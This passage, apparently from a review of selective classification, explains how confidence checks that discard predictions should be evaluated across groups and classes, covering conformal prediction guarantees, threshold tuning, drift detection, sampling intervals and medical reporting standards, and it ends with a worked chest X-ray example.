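Some studies compare only how many predictions a check keeps in each group. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) used Waterbirds to test three models that classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the categories. They set the threshold to keep about 80% of predictions overall. When the confidence score was the difference between the two highest raw outputs, coverage in the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage.

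Using the highest raw output alone narrowed this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among all kept predictions by 1.5 to 2.3 points. The same change was not worthwhile on NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object photographed in six types of setting. It raised the overall error rate by about 4 points and the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points, and for one of the three models it did not narrow the coverage gap.

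A score made of random numbers would discard every group at the same rate, so it would have no gap. Sahoo and colleagues therefore tested whether the alternative score did better than adding random noise to the usual one. It did better on Waterbirds, but on NICO++ it roughly matched the noisy scores for two models and did worse for the third.

Sahoo and colleagues also pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. Switching between land and water backgrounds changed the usual score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. This suggests that the score partly reflects whether the bird and its background belong together, although the pasted images may differ from real photographs. All the groups in this study are backgrounds or settings, and they warn against applying the results to people without a separate audit.

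Equal coverage is also a doubtful goal. In the two-group example, a perfect check would keep 97% of predictions in group A and 80% in group B, because the classifier makes more errors in group B. Comparing the groups on the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions lost avoids this problem, since a perfect check would catch every error and lose no correct predictions in either group.

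*Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of software that predicts pupils' answers to mathematics questions, has the same difficulty. A check discarded 19% to 22% of predictions for each gender, but 15% to 18% for Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for Years 9 to 11. The paper attributes the higher rates for older pupils to the harder questions they face, and does not consider the difference unfair. That may be right, but discard rates alone cannot show whether the extra discarded predictions were mostly wrong or mostly correct.

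### Missed cases in a rare class

When one class is more dangerous to miss than another, researchers may measure errors in that class alone. *Not Just How Much, But Where* does this for diabetic eye disease, using 39,970 retinal photographs in four grades, of which the two severe ones require treatment. Its main measure is the fraction of kept severe-grade photographs that the classifier labelled as mild or healthy.

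When 80% of all photographs were kept, that fraction was 43.9% when the check used the largest probability and 30.2% under the best of ten rules. That rule runs the classifier 30 times with slightly different parameters. For each severe grade, it divides the variance of the grade's probability across the runs by twice its average, and the larger result is the score.

A probability close to zero has little room to vary, which makes the classifier look too certain about rare grades. The division corrects for this. Two rules that used the undivided variance missed 37.9% and 40.9%. A different rule ranked first when the 30 runs were produced in another common way, so the study does not identify one best rule for all classifiers.

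Even the best rule left three in ten of the kept severe cases with a mild or healthy label. The measure also doesn't count severe cases that the check discards. A rule that targets uncertainty about severe grades might score better on it by sending most severe cases to a specialist, including many that the classifier had graded correctly. That may be good for patients, but to plan for it, a clinic would need to know the share of correct predictions lost in each grade.

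### An overall guarantee that fails the minority

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov studied conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible categories for each input and guarantees that the sets contain the right category at a chosen average rate. With two categories, the system can keep a prediction when the set contains one category and discard it when the set contains both.

One study predicted whether 2,039 compounds pass from the blood into the brain, using prediction sets with a 90% guarantee of containing the right category. The sets contained the right category for 90.2% of compounds overall, but for only 64.8% of the minority that do not pass. The system kept 95% of its predictions, and 89.7% of these were right. Among the kept predictions for compounds in the minority class, only 58.4% were right.

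Because the overall rate is a weighted average, any surplus in the majority must balance a shortfall in the minority:

minority shortfall = (majority fraction ÷ minority fraction) × majority surplus

The majority's rate was 98.1%, a surplus of 8.1 points, and there were 3.26 majority compounds for each minority one. Multiplying these two figures gives a minority shortfall of 26 points, close to the measured 25. In a data set of compounds tested in clinical trials, where non-toxic compounds outnumbered toxic ones by 12 to 1, the sets contained the right category for only 4.2% of the toxic compounds. In a nearly balanced data set, the minority's rate was 89.4%.

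### Separate thresholds for each class

The standard remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category, using labelled examples of that category. On the blood-to-brain data, this raised the minority category's rate from 64.8% to 90.3%, and 88.8% of its kept predictions were then correct.

The system discarded more predictions to achieve this improvement than the paper suggests. The average set grew from 1.05 categories to 1.26. Since a set can contain at most two, at least 26% of compounds must have received both, so the system discarded at least 26% of its predictions, up from 5%. If these set sizes are correct, the paper's statement that the overall fraction kept barely changed must be wrong.

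The original figures also imply that the classifier was wrong on at most about 15% of compounds. The new thresholds therefore discarded correct predictions for at least 11% of all compounds, compared with at most 5% before. On the clinical-trial data, the average set grew to 1.75 categories, so the system discarded at least three quarters of its predictions.

A rare class also provides few examples for setting its threshold. The clinical-trial data contained 112 toxic compounds, about 28 of which were available to set the threshold. The method ranks these by how poorly the classifier recognised them and, for a 90% guarantee, places the threshold at the second worst. One unusual compound can therefore move the threshold considerably.

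Conformal prediction compares every possible category with that category's own threshold. A simpler check applies only the predicted category's threshold. Even if the N1 threshold were lenient, for example, an N1 segment that the network labelled as REM would still have to pass the threshold for REM.

### Separate thresholds for groups of people

An operator who knows each person's group could lower the threshold for group B until the check loses the same share of correct predictions as in group A. That would probably raise the error rate among group B's kept predictions, which is already 5.9%. Raising the threshold would reduce those errors but lose more than 70% of the group's correct predictions. No threshold can fix both problems, so someone has to decide which matters more.

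Separate thresholds for each group can also lose more correct predictions overall for the same number of errors caught. This happens if the scores are accurate probabilities in both groups and the harm from an error or a discard doesn't depend on the group, because Chow's rule then gives one threshold for everyone. This reasoning doesn't hold if the scores are too low or too high in one group. Engineers can check for this by comparing the groups' error rates among predictions with similar scores. Correcting the scores may then help both groups.

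Discrimination law may rule out setting a different threshold for each group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Whether such a law covers a threshold for discarding predictions depends on the country and the use.

Retraining the classifier avoids using group membership during operation. Jones and colleagues used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which trains networks to minimise the average loss in whichever group is doing worst. Discarding these networks' suspected errors then consistently improved accuracy in the worst group, at a rate close to that of the imaginary check with equal shares, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Training this way requires group labels for the training data, which developers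 may not have.

Researchers have also designed discard rules to treat groups equally. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) credits Yin and colleagues (2024) with algorithms that balance discards across groups. The paper argues that such methods usually consider only a few broad groups and can leave differences between smaller subgroups uncorrected.

### Tables for each group

The least intrusive remedy is to publish the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions lost for every class and group, which requires group labels only for the test data. The main objection is that small groups contain few errors. If a group has 200 members and the classifier is wrong on 5% of them, it makes ten errors, and catching one more or one fewer changes the share caught by ten percentage points. Such figures need confidence intervals, which get wider when people are divided into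 finer subgroups.

Sahoo and colleagues leave out a group's error rate if the check kept fewer than 25 of its predictions. This is reasonable, since a percentage based on so few predictions is unstable, but a group can fall below the limit because the check discarded nearly all of its predictions. A table should therefore give each group's numbers of correct and wrong predictions, both kept and discarded, even where it omits the percentages.

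These counts would also help expose deliberate misuse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could cite uncertainty as an excuse for withholding decisions from people they would rather not serve. If a check loses far more correct predictions in one group than in another, and the classifier is equally accurate on both, the institution should have to explain why. The cause may be innocent, as it presumably is for REM sleep, but a table with only overall figures would hide the difference, so nobody would know to ask about it.

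## Reporting practice: thresholds, sampling error and a complete example

A table of counts shows how a check performed on one set of test cases at one threshold. To judge how the check will perform on new cases, readers also need to know which data the developers used to choose that threshold and how many wrong predictions the test set contained.

### Choosing the threshold on separate data

Suppose engineers have collected 20 wrong predictions and place the threshold just above the 19th-lowest score, so that the check catches 19 of the 20, or 95%. The 20 scores divide the scale into 21 intervals, and a new error from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of them. Only 19 of the intervals lie below the threshold, so on average the check will catch 90.5% of new errors. The threshold fits the errors used to choose it a little better than it fits new ones. With 500 errors, the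 average for new ones is 475 ÷ 501, or 94.8%, so this bias almost disappears.

Chance matters more than this bias. If many teams each set a threshold from 20 errors, about 95% of those thresholds would catch between 75% and 99% of future errors. The share of correct predictions lost also varies, sometimes abruptly. In check B, the imaginary check described earlier, the last 50 errors outrank 60% of the correct predictions. If its developers aim to catch about 90% of errors, a difference of one error in the tuning data can change the loss from 0% to 60%.

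Engineers therefore need three separate sets of labelled data. They train the classifier on the first, choose the score and the threshold on the second, and count the four cells on the third. If a threshold chosen to catch 95% of errors catches 93% on the test set, the report should give 93%. Adjusting the threshold until it catches 95% there too would make the test set part of the tuning data, with no independent data left for testing.

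### What the threshold aims for

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* shows how a target that looks reasonable can produce a useless threshold. The researchers combined three photograph collections, two image networks and four confidence scores into 24 monitors, and tested each against nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar categories, three kinds of image damage and three kinds of deliberate manipulation.

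At first they chose thresholds by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of discarded predictions that were wrong. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold discarded every test image. This can happen because a check that discards everything has an F1 of 2e ÷ (1 + e), where e is the error rate in the tuning data. That is only 0.10 when 5% of predictions are wrong, but 0.89 when 80% are wrong, as they may be in a tuning set full of damaged images.

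They then tried two remedies. One was to rebalance the tuning data so that wrong and correct predictions were about equally common. The other was to replace F1 with the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions kept:

g-mean = √(c·(1 − l))

This is zero for a check that discards everything, whatever the error rate, and 0.88 in the running example. In the experiments, tuning for F1 with rebalancing generally caught more errors, while tuning for the g-mean lost fewer correct predictions. A rule common in the literature, which keeps 95% of correct predictions in the tuning data, lost even fewer but also caught fewer errors. None of these targets accounts for the relative harm of an error and a discard, so a developer who can estimate this cost ratio should use it instead.

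### Carrying a threshold to new conditions

The same study compared four kinds of tuning data. Thresholds worked best when tuned on ordinary images together with examples of the threat the monitor would face. Developers can seldom do this, because a monitor is partly meant to handle threats that nobody foresaw.

Adding examples of the other eight threats was a poor substitute. When the g-mean was the target, it gave worse results than tuning on ordinary images alone. Once those eight threats were included, adding the right one made no significant difference, probably because its images were a small part of the total. The study compares its options by ranks and significance tests, so it shows which choice did better but not how many errors or correct predictions the choice affected.

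A threshold is fixed, so its effect changes when the scores shift. If fog lowers every score, the check discards a larger share of both errors and correct predictions. If a new camera makes the classifier more confident about everything, the check discards a smaller share of both. It can also catch a smaller share of errors while losing a larger share of correct predictions, when the scores of wrong predictions rise and those of correct ones fall. The transfers between tasks described earlier show how large these changes can be.

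### Noticing drift without labels

Conditions also change after a system is deployed. Operators see every score immediately but learn the correct answers late or never, so they want to detect problems from the scores alone. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with four classifiers that label text sent to a language model as safe or harmful.

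The detector stores a sample of scores from the start of operation and compares it with a window of the latest 100 or 200 scores. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a limit. Each of the 800 simulated streams consisted of 500 harmless texts followed by 300 texts of another kind, most of them harmful. The detector raised an alarm in every stream. For 106 streams, however, the alarm came before the change or the detector also raised an alarm in a matching stream with no change. The other 694 (86.8%) were clean detections. With the 100-score window, the alarm came about 40 texts after the change.

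In these streams, every text after the change came from the new source. In a simulation where only a constant share of the texts did, this detector detected the change four times out of five only when that share was at least 20%. A method that accumulates small deviations over time detected a share of 4%, but needed about 930 texts to do so.

Leong stresses that the experiment measures the detection of a change in scores, which is not the same as a loss of accuracy. The false alarms support this distinction. When the harmless texts came from five sources instead of one, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, although no harmful texts had arrived.

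The fraction of inputs discarded is another signal that needs no labels, and it is just as ambiguous. The table gives two possible explanations for a hypothetical rise from 22% to 30% in the running example.

| Per 10,000 inputs | Before | Classifier makes more errors | Check loses more correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 2,175 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong predictions | 500 | 1,570 | 500 |
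| Errors that get through | 25 | 79 | 25 |
| Correct predictions discarded | 1,700 | 1,509 | 2,525 |
| Share of errors caught | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Share of correct predictions lost | 17.9% | 17.9% | 26.6% |

In the middle case, three times as many errors reach the user. In the last, users are as safe as before, but the fallback does much more unnecessary work. Reviewing the discarded cases would distinguish the two, since about half of them would be errors in the middle case and 16% in the last.

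That review cannot reveal a fall in the share of errors caught, because missed errors are among the kept predictions. Someone also has to label a large random sample of those. At an error rate of 0.32%, a sample of 1,000 contains about three errors. If the rate doubled, the next sample would contain about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How certain the two shares are

Even when nothing has changed, a test on a limited number of cases gives only an estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. For an observed share p in n cases, it contains every true rate that would lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one:

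(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

| Observed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 475 of 500 errors caught | 95% | 92.7% to 96.6% |
| 95 of 100 errors caught | 95% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 19 of 20 errors caught | 95% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 1,700 of 9,500 correct predictions lost | 17.9% | 17.1% to 18.7% |

With only 20 errors, the check might let through anywhere from one error in 100 to almost one in four. Readers can't see this uncertainty if a report gives "95%" without the counts.

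The first and last rows come from the same 10,000 predictions, but the interval for errors caught is more than twice as wide as the interval for correct predictions lost. A good classifier makes few errors, so its developers have far fewer cases for estimating the share of errors caught than for estimating the share of correct predictions lost. The imbalance grows as classifiers improve. A classifier that is right 99% of the time makes about 100 errors in 10,000 predictions, which is the case in the second row. For a class or group on which the classifier is usually wrong, the share of correct predictions lost is the less certain figure.

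A count of zero also needs an interval. In the benchmark of missing options, the model Jev wrongly rejected none of 109 answerable requests. When the observed count is zero, the upper end of the Wilson interval simplifies to z² ÷ (n + z²), or 3.84 ÷ 112.84 = 3.4%. If Jev's true rate of wrongful rejection were r, the chance of seeing no wrongful rejections would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁹. That chance is 33% for a true rate of 1%, so a perfect record would not be surprising. It drops to about 2.3% for a true rate of 3.4%, and is lower still for higher rates. Jev would have needed a perfect record on about 380 requests to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

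These intervals assume independent cases. Frames from one drive share the same weather, road and camera, so 10,000 frames from 50 drives contain far less information than 10,000 frames from 10,000 drives. For such data, the intervals should reflect the number of drives, for example by resampling whole drives instead of single frames. The intervals also do not account for drift or wrong labels, and a larger test set would not fix either problem.

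### Methods that guarantee an error rate

Some methods use the statistics of sampling to choose the threshold itself. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, take a finished classifier, a confidence score, a set of labelled examples, a target for the error rate among kept predictions and an allowed probability of failure. Their algorithm works as follows:

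1. Pick a threshold in the middle of the ranked examples and count the predictions kept and the errors among them.
2. From these counts, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate among kept predictions.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a more lenient threshold, and otherwise a stricter one.
4. Repeat until the search has narrowed to one threshold, then output it with its bound.

The bound has to allow for the number of thresholds tried, because one of several may look good by luck. In the running example, 25 of the 7,825 kept predictions were wrong. If the developers had fixed the threshold beforehand, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.45%. A search through 10,000 examples may need to try as many as 14 thresholds. If the developers tried that many and divide the 5% risk of failure equally among them, the bound rises to about 0.53%.

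Conformal prediction instead guarantees that its sets of categories contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. This requires exchangeable data, which means that the labelled examples and the new inputs would be equally likely in any order. If a developer keeps only the sets with a single category, their error rate is normally higher than 5%, as Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023) explain in *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*. With two categories, a set that contains both can't be wrong, so the errors concentrate in the single-category sets. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 sets contain one category and the other 600 contain both. The 50 expected errors all fall among those 400, an error rate of 12.5%.

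Empty sets are always wrong, so they account for some of the errors. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the general formula for two categories:

error rate among kept predictions = (chosen error rate − fraction of empty sets) ÷ fraction of single-category sets

The formula is exact when the system receives the correct answer after every prediction. Most systems calibrate only once, before they run, so their guarantee needs an extra margin that earlier papers left out.

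### Why a guarantee does not limit the losses

These guarantees cover only the predictions that the check keeps. A second check for the running example might keep just 1,000 of the 10,000 predictions, all of them correct. If its threshold were fixed beforehand, its developers could claim an error rate below 0.3%, which is better than the original check's 0.45%. But it would lose 8,500 of the 9,500 correct predictions, or 89%.

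This also happens with real data. When Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested the method on predicting whether chemicals are biodegradable, no setting kept more than about 40% of predictions. In another test, the method could reach very low error rates, but perhaps only by discarding an unacceptable number of predictions.

Limiting the losses requires a second promise, about coverage. With k for the error rate among kept predictions and e for the base error rate, the share of correct predictions lost is:

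l = 1 − coverage·(1 − k) ÷ (1 − e)

If a method guarantees a coverage of at least 78% and an error rate of at most 0.5%, and the base error rate is 5%, the check can lose at most 18.3% of correct predictions.

Two methods from 2026 offer both guarantees. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) first chooses which inputs to accept, with a minimum for the fraction accepted, and then builds conformal sets for those inputs. The choice has to treat the labelled examples and the new input alike, or the accepted ones would no longer be exchangeable. The set for an accepted input may still contain several categories. A system that can act only on a single category would have to discard those sets too, so the fraction of inputs it can act on may fall below the minimum.

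*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) bounds the error rate among kept predictions, the fraction kept and the net benefit at the same time. Yu and Liu point out that a system can trivially satisfy a limit on errors by answering very few inputs. Their method needs separate data for training, choosing candidate thresholds and the final calculation, and it reports failure if no candidate meets both limits. It gave tighter bounds than a standard method on photographs and on one collection of labelled scenes, but a simpler method did better on another.

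New data must also resemble the calibration data. Leong calibrated conformal sets to contain the right label 90% of the time. One classifier's sets contained it for 91% of texts before a change to reworded harmful prompts and for 39.5% afterwards. Adjusting the calibration to resemble the new texts raised this to 78.5%, but added at most 1.5 percentage points for the other three classifiers. This was a hard test because all the calibration texts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Leong did not measure how many predictions the adjusted system would have discarded, so the number of correct predictions lost is unknown.

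### What medical reporting rules ask for

Medical researchers have long dealt with tests that come back neither positive nor negative. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) warn against leaving such results out of accuracy calculations, giving the example of a study of CT scans for bladder cancer. About 15% of the scans were readable but inconclusive. When these were left out, 99% of positive results were correct. Shinkins and colleagues argue that the inconclusive scans should count as positive, because the patients would have needed further examination. When they were counted this way, only 58% of positive results were correct.

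In the same way, a report on the running example that gave only the 99.7% accuracy among kept predictions would leave out 2,175 cases.

Shinkins and colleagues distinguish valid from invalid inconclusive results. A contaminated sample gives an invalid result, and repeating the test may solve the problem. A valid inconclusive result comes from a test that worked properly but fell between a clear positive and a clear negative, and repeating it should give much the same result. Most predictions discarded for a low confidence score are valid inconclusive results, whereas a photograph too blurred to analyse gives an invalid one. Shinkins and colleagues recommend a table with three rows (positive, negative and inconclusive) and two columns (disease present and absent), with invalid results and their causes listed separately.

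The main reporting standard for such studies is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). Item 15 of the 2015 version asks authors to state "How indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled." The EQUATOR Network's explanation of the item, *15. Indeterminate results*, encourages authors always to report how often such results occurred and why. It warns that ignoring these results can bias the accuracy estimate if they don't occur at random, and the cases a confidence check discards never do. It still lists ignoring them as an option, so an author who leaves every discarded case out of the accuracy calculation and says so has met the wording of the item.

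Many authors report less than that. Shinkins and colleagues used reviews covering 1,156 studies published under the earlier version of STARD and found that only 35% had reported inconclusive results adequately. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies published in European Radiology?* examined 114 later articles and found that fewer than 20% met item 15. Fewer than 20% also gave the table of test results against true diagnoses, which readers need to check the published percentages.

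STARD-AI, an extension for artificial intelligence, appeared in 2025. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the plan for the extension, explained that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms was published without AI-specific guidance. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) notes that STARD-AI is long and lacks detailed instructions for authors.

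Even the three-row table that Shinkins and colleagues recommend is not quite enough for a classifier with a check. It shows how many people with the disease got no answer, but not what the classifier would have answered, so readers can't tell which discarded predictions were errors and can't calculate either share. Splitting the inconclusive row by the withheld prediction fixes this, and the developer only has to save the predictions that the check discards.

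### A complete report for the running example

Suppose the 10,000 predictions come from a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis. The four overall counts are from the running example, and the other details are invented to show what a report should contain.

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,800 | 1,700 | 9,500 |
| Wrong | 25 | 475 | 500 |
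| Total | 7,825 | 2,175 | 10,000 |

| Quantity | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 95% | 92.7% to 96.6% |
| Share of correct predictions lost | 17.9% | 17.1% to 18.7% |
| Base error rate | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Coverage | 78% | 77.4% to 79.0% |
| Error rate among kept predictions | 0.32% | 0.22% to 0.47% |

The report then describes how the developers obtained these figures and what happens to the discarded cases.

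| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test data | 10,000 X-rays, one per patient, from two hospitals that supplied no training or tuning data |
| Threshold | The check discards a prediction if its largest probability is below 0.92. The developers chose this value on 10,000 other X-rays, where it caught 485 of 510 errors and lost 1,690 of 9,490 correct predictions. They did not change it after seeing the test data. |
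| Fallback | A radiologist reads each discarded X-ray within a day, without seeing the prediction. In the test, radiologists made 10 mistakes on the 475 cases that the classifier had wrong and 34 on the 1,700 that it had right. |
| Whole system | 69 errors in 10,000 cases (0.7%) |
| Checks during use | Every three months, radiologists read 2,000 randomly chosen X-rays whose predictions the check kept. |

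Two alternative operating points let a hospital with different priorities see what another threshold would do. The figures in the outer columns are illustrative.

| | More lenient | Chosen | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 400 of 500 (80%) | 475 of 500 (95%) | 495 of 500 (99%) |
| Correct predictions lost | 570 of 9,500 (6%) | 1,700 of 9,500 (17.9%) | 4,275 of 9,500 (45%) |
| Coverage | 90% | 78% | 52% |
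| Error rate among kept predictions | 1.1% | 0.32% | 0.10% |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the chosen one catches 75 more errors and loses 1,130 more correct predictions, about 15 for each additional error. Moving to the next stricter threshold loses about 129 correct predictions for each additional error. A hospital can compare these figures with the number of extra readings it would accept to avoid one missed diagnosis.

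The last table gives the results by true diagnosis, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| True diagnosis | Errors caught | Correct predictions lost | Error rate among kept predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 194 of 200 (93.6% to 98.6%) | 900 of 6,800 (12.5% to 14.1%) | 0.10% |
| Pneumonia | 143 of 150 (90.7% to 97.7%) | 480 of 2,050 (21.6% to 25.3%) | 0.44% |
| Tuberculosis | 138 of 150 (86.5% to 95.4%) | 320 of 650 (45.4% to 53.1%) | 3.5% |

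Among tuberculosis patients, the check discards almost half of the correct predictions, and about one in 29 of the predictions it keeps is wrong. Readers can't see either problem from the overall figures.

Readers can use the four counts to calculate both shares, the base error rate, the coverage, the error rate among kept predictions and, if the cases are independent, all the intervals. They can also recover the counts from the base error rate, the two shares and the number of inputs, as shown at the start. The coverage and the error rate among kept predictions can replace the two shares in that calculation, but the base error rate is still needed.

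Readers can't calculate the rest from the four counts. The results at other thresholds depend on the full ranking of scores, and the error rate of the whole system depends on how the radiologists did on each group of discarded cases. The developers also have to state where the data came from and when they fixed the threshold. Readers can calculate the totals from a breakdown by diagnosis, but not the reverse, so a developer with room for only one table should publish the breakdown.
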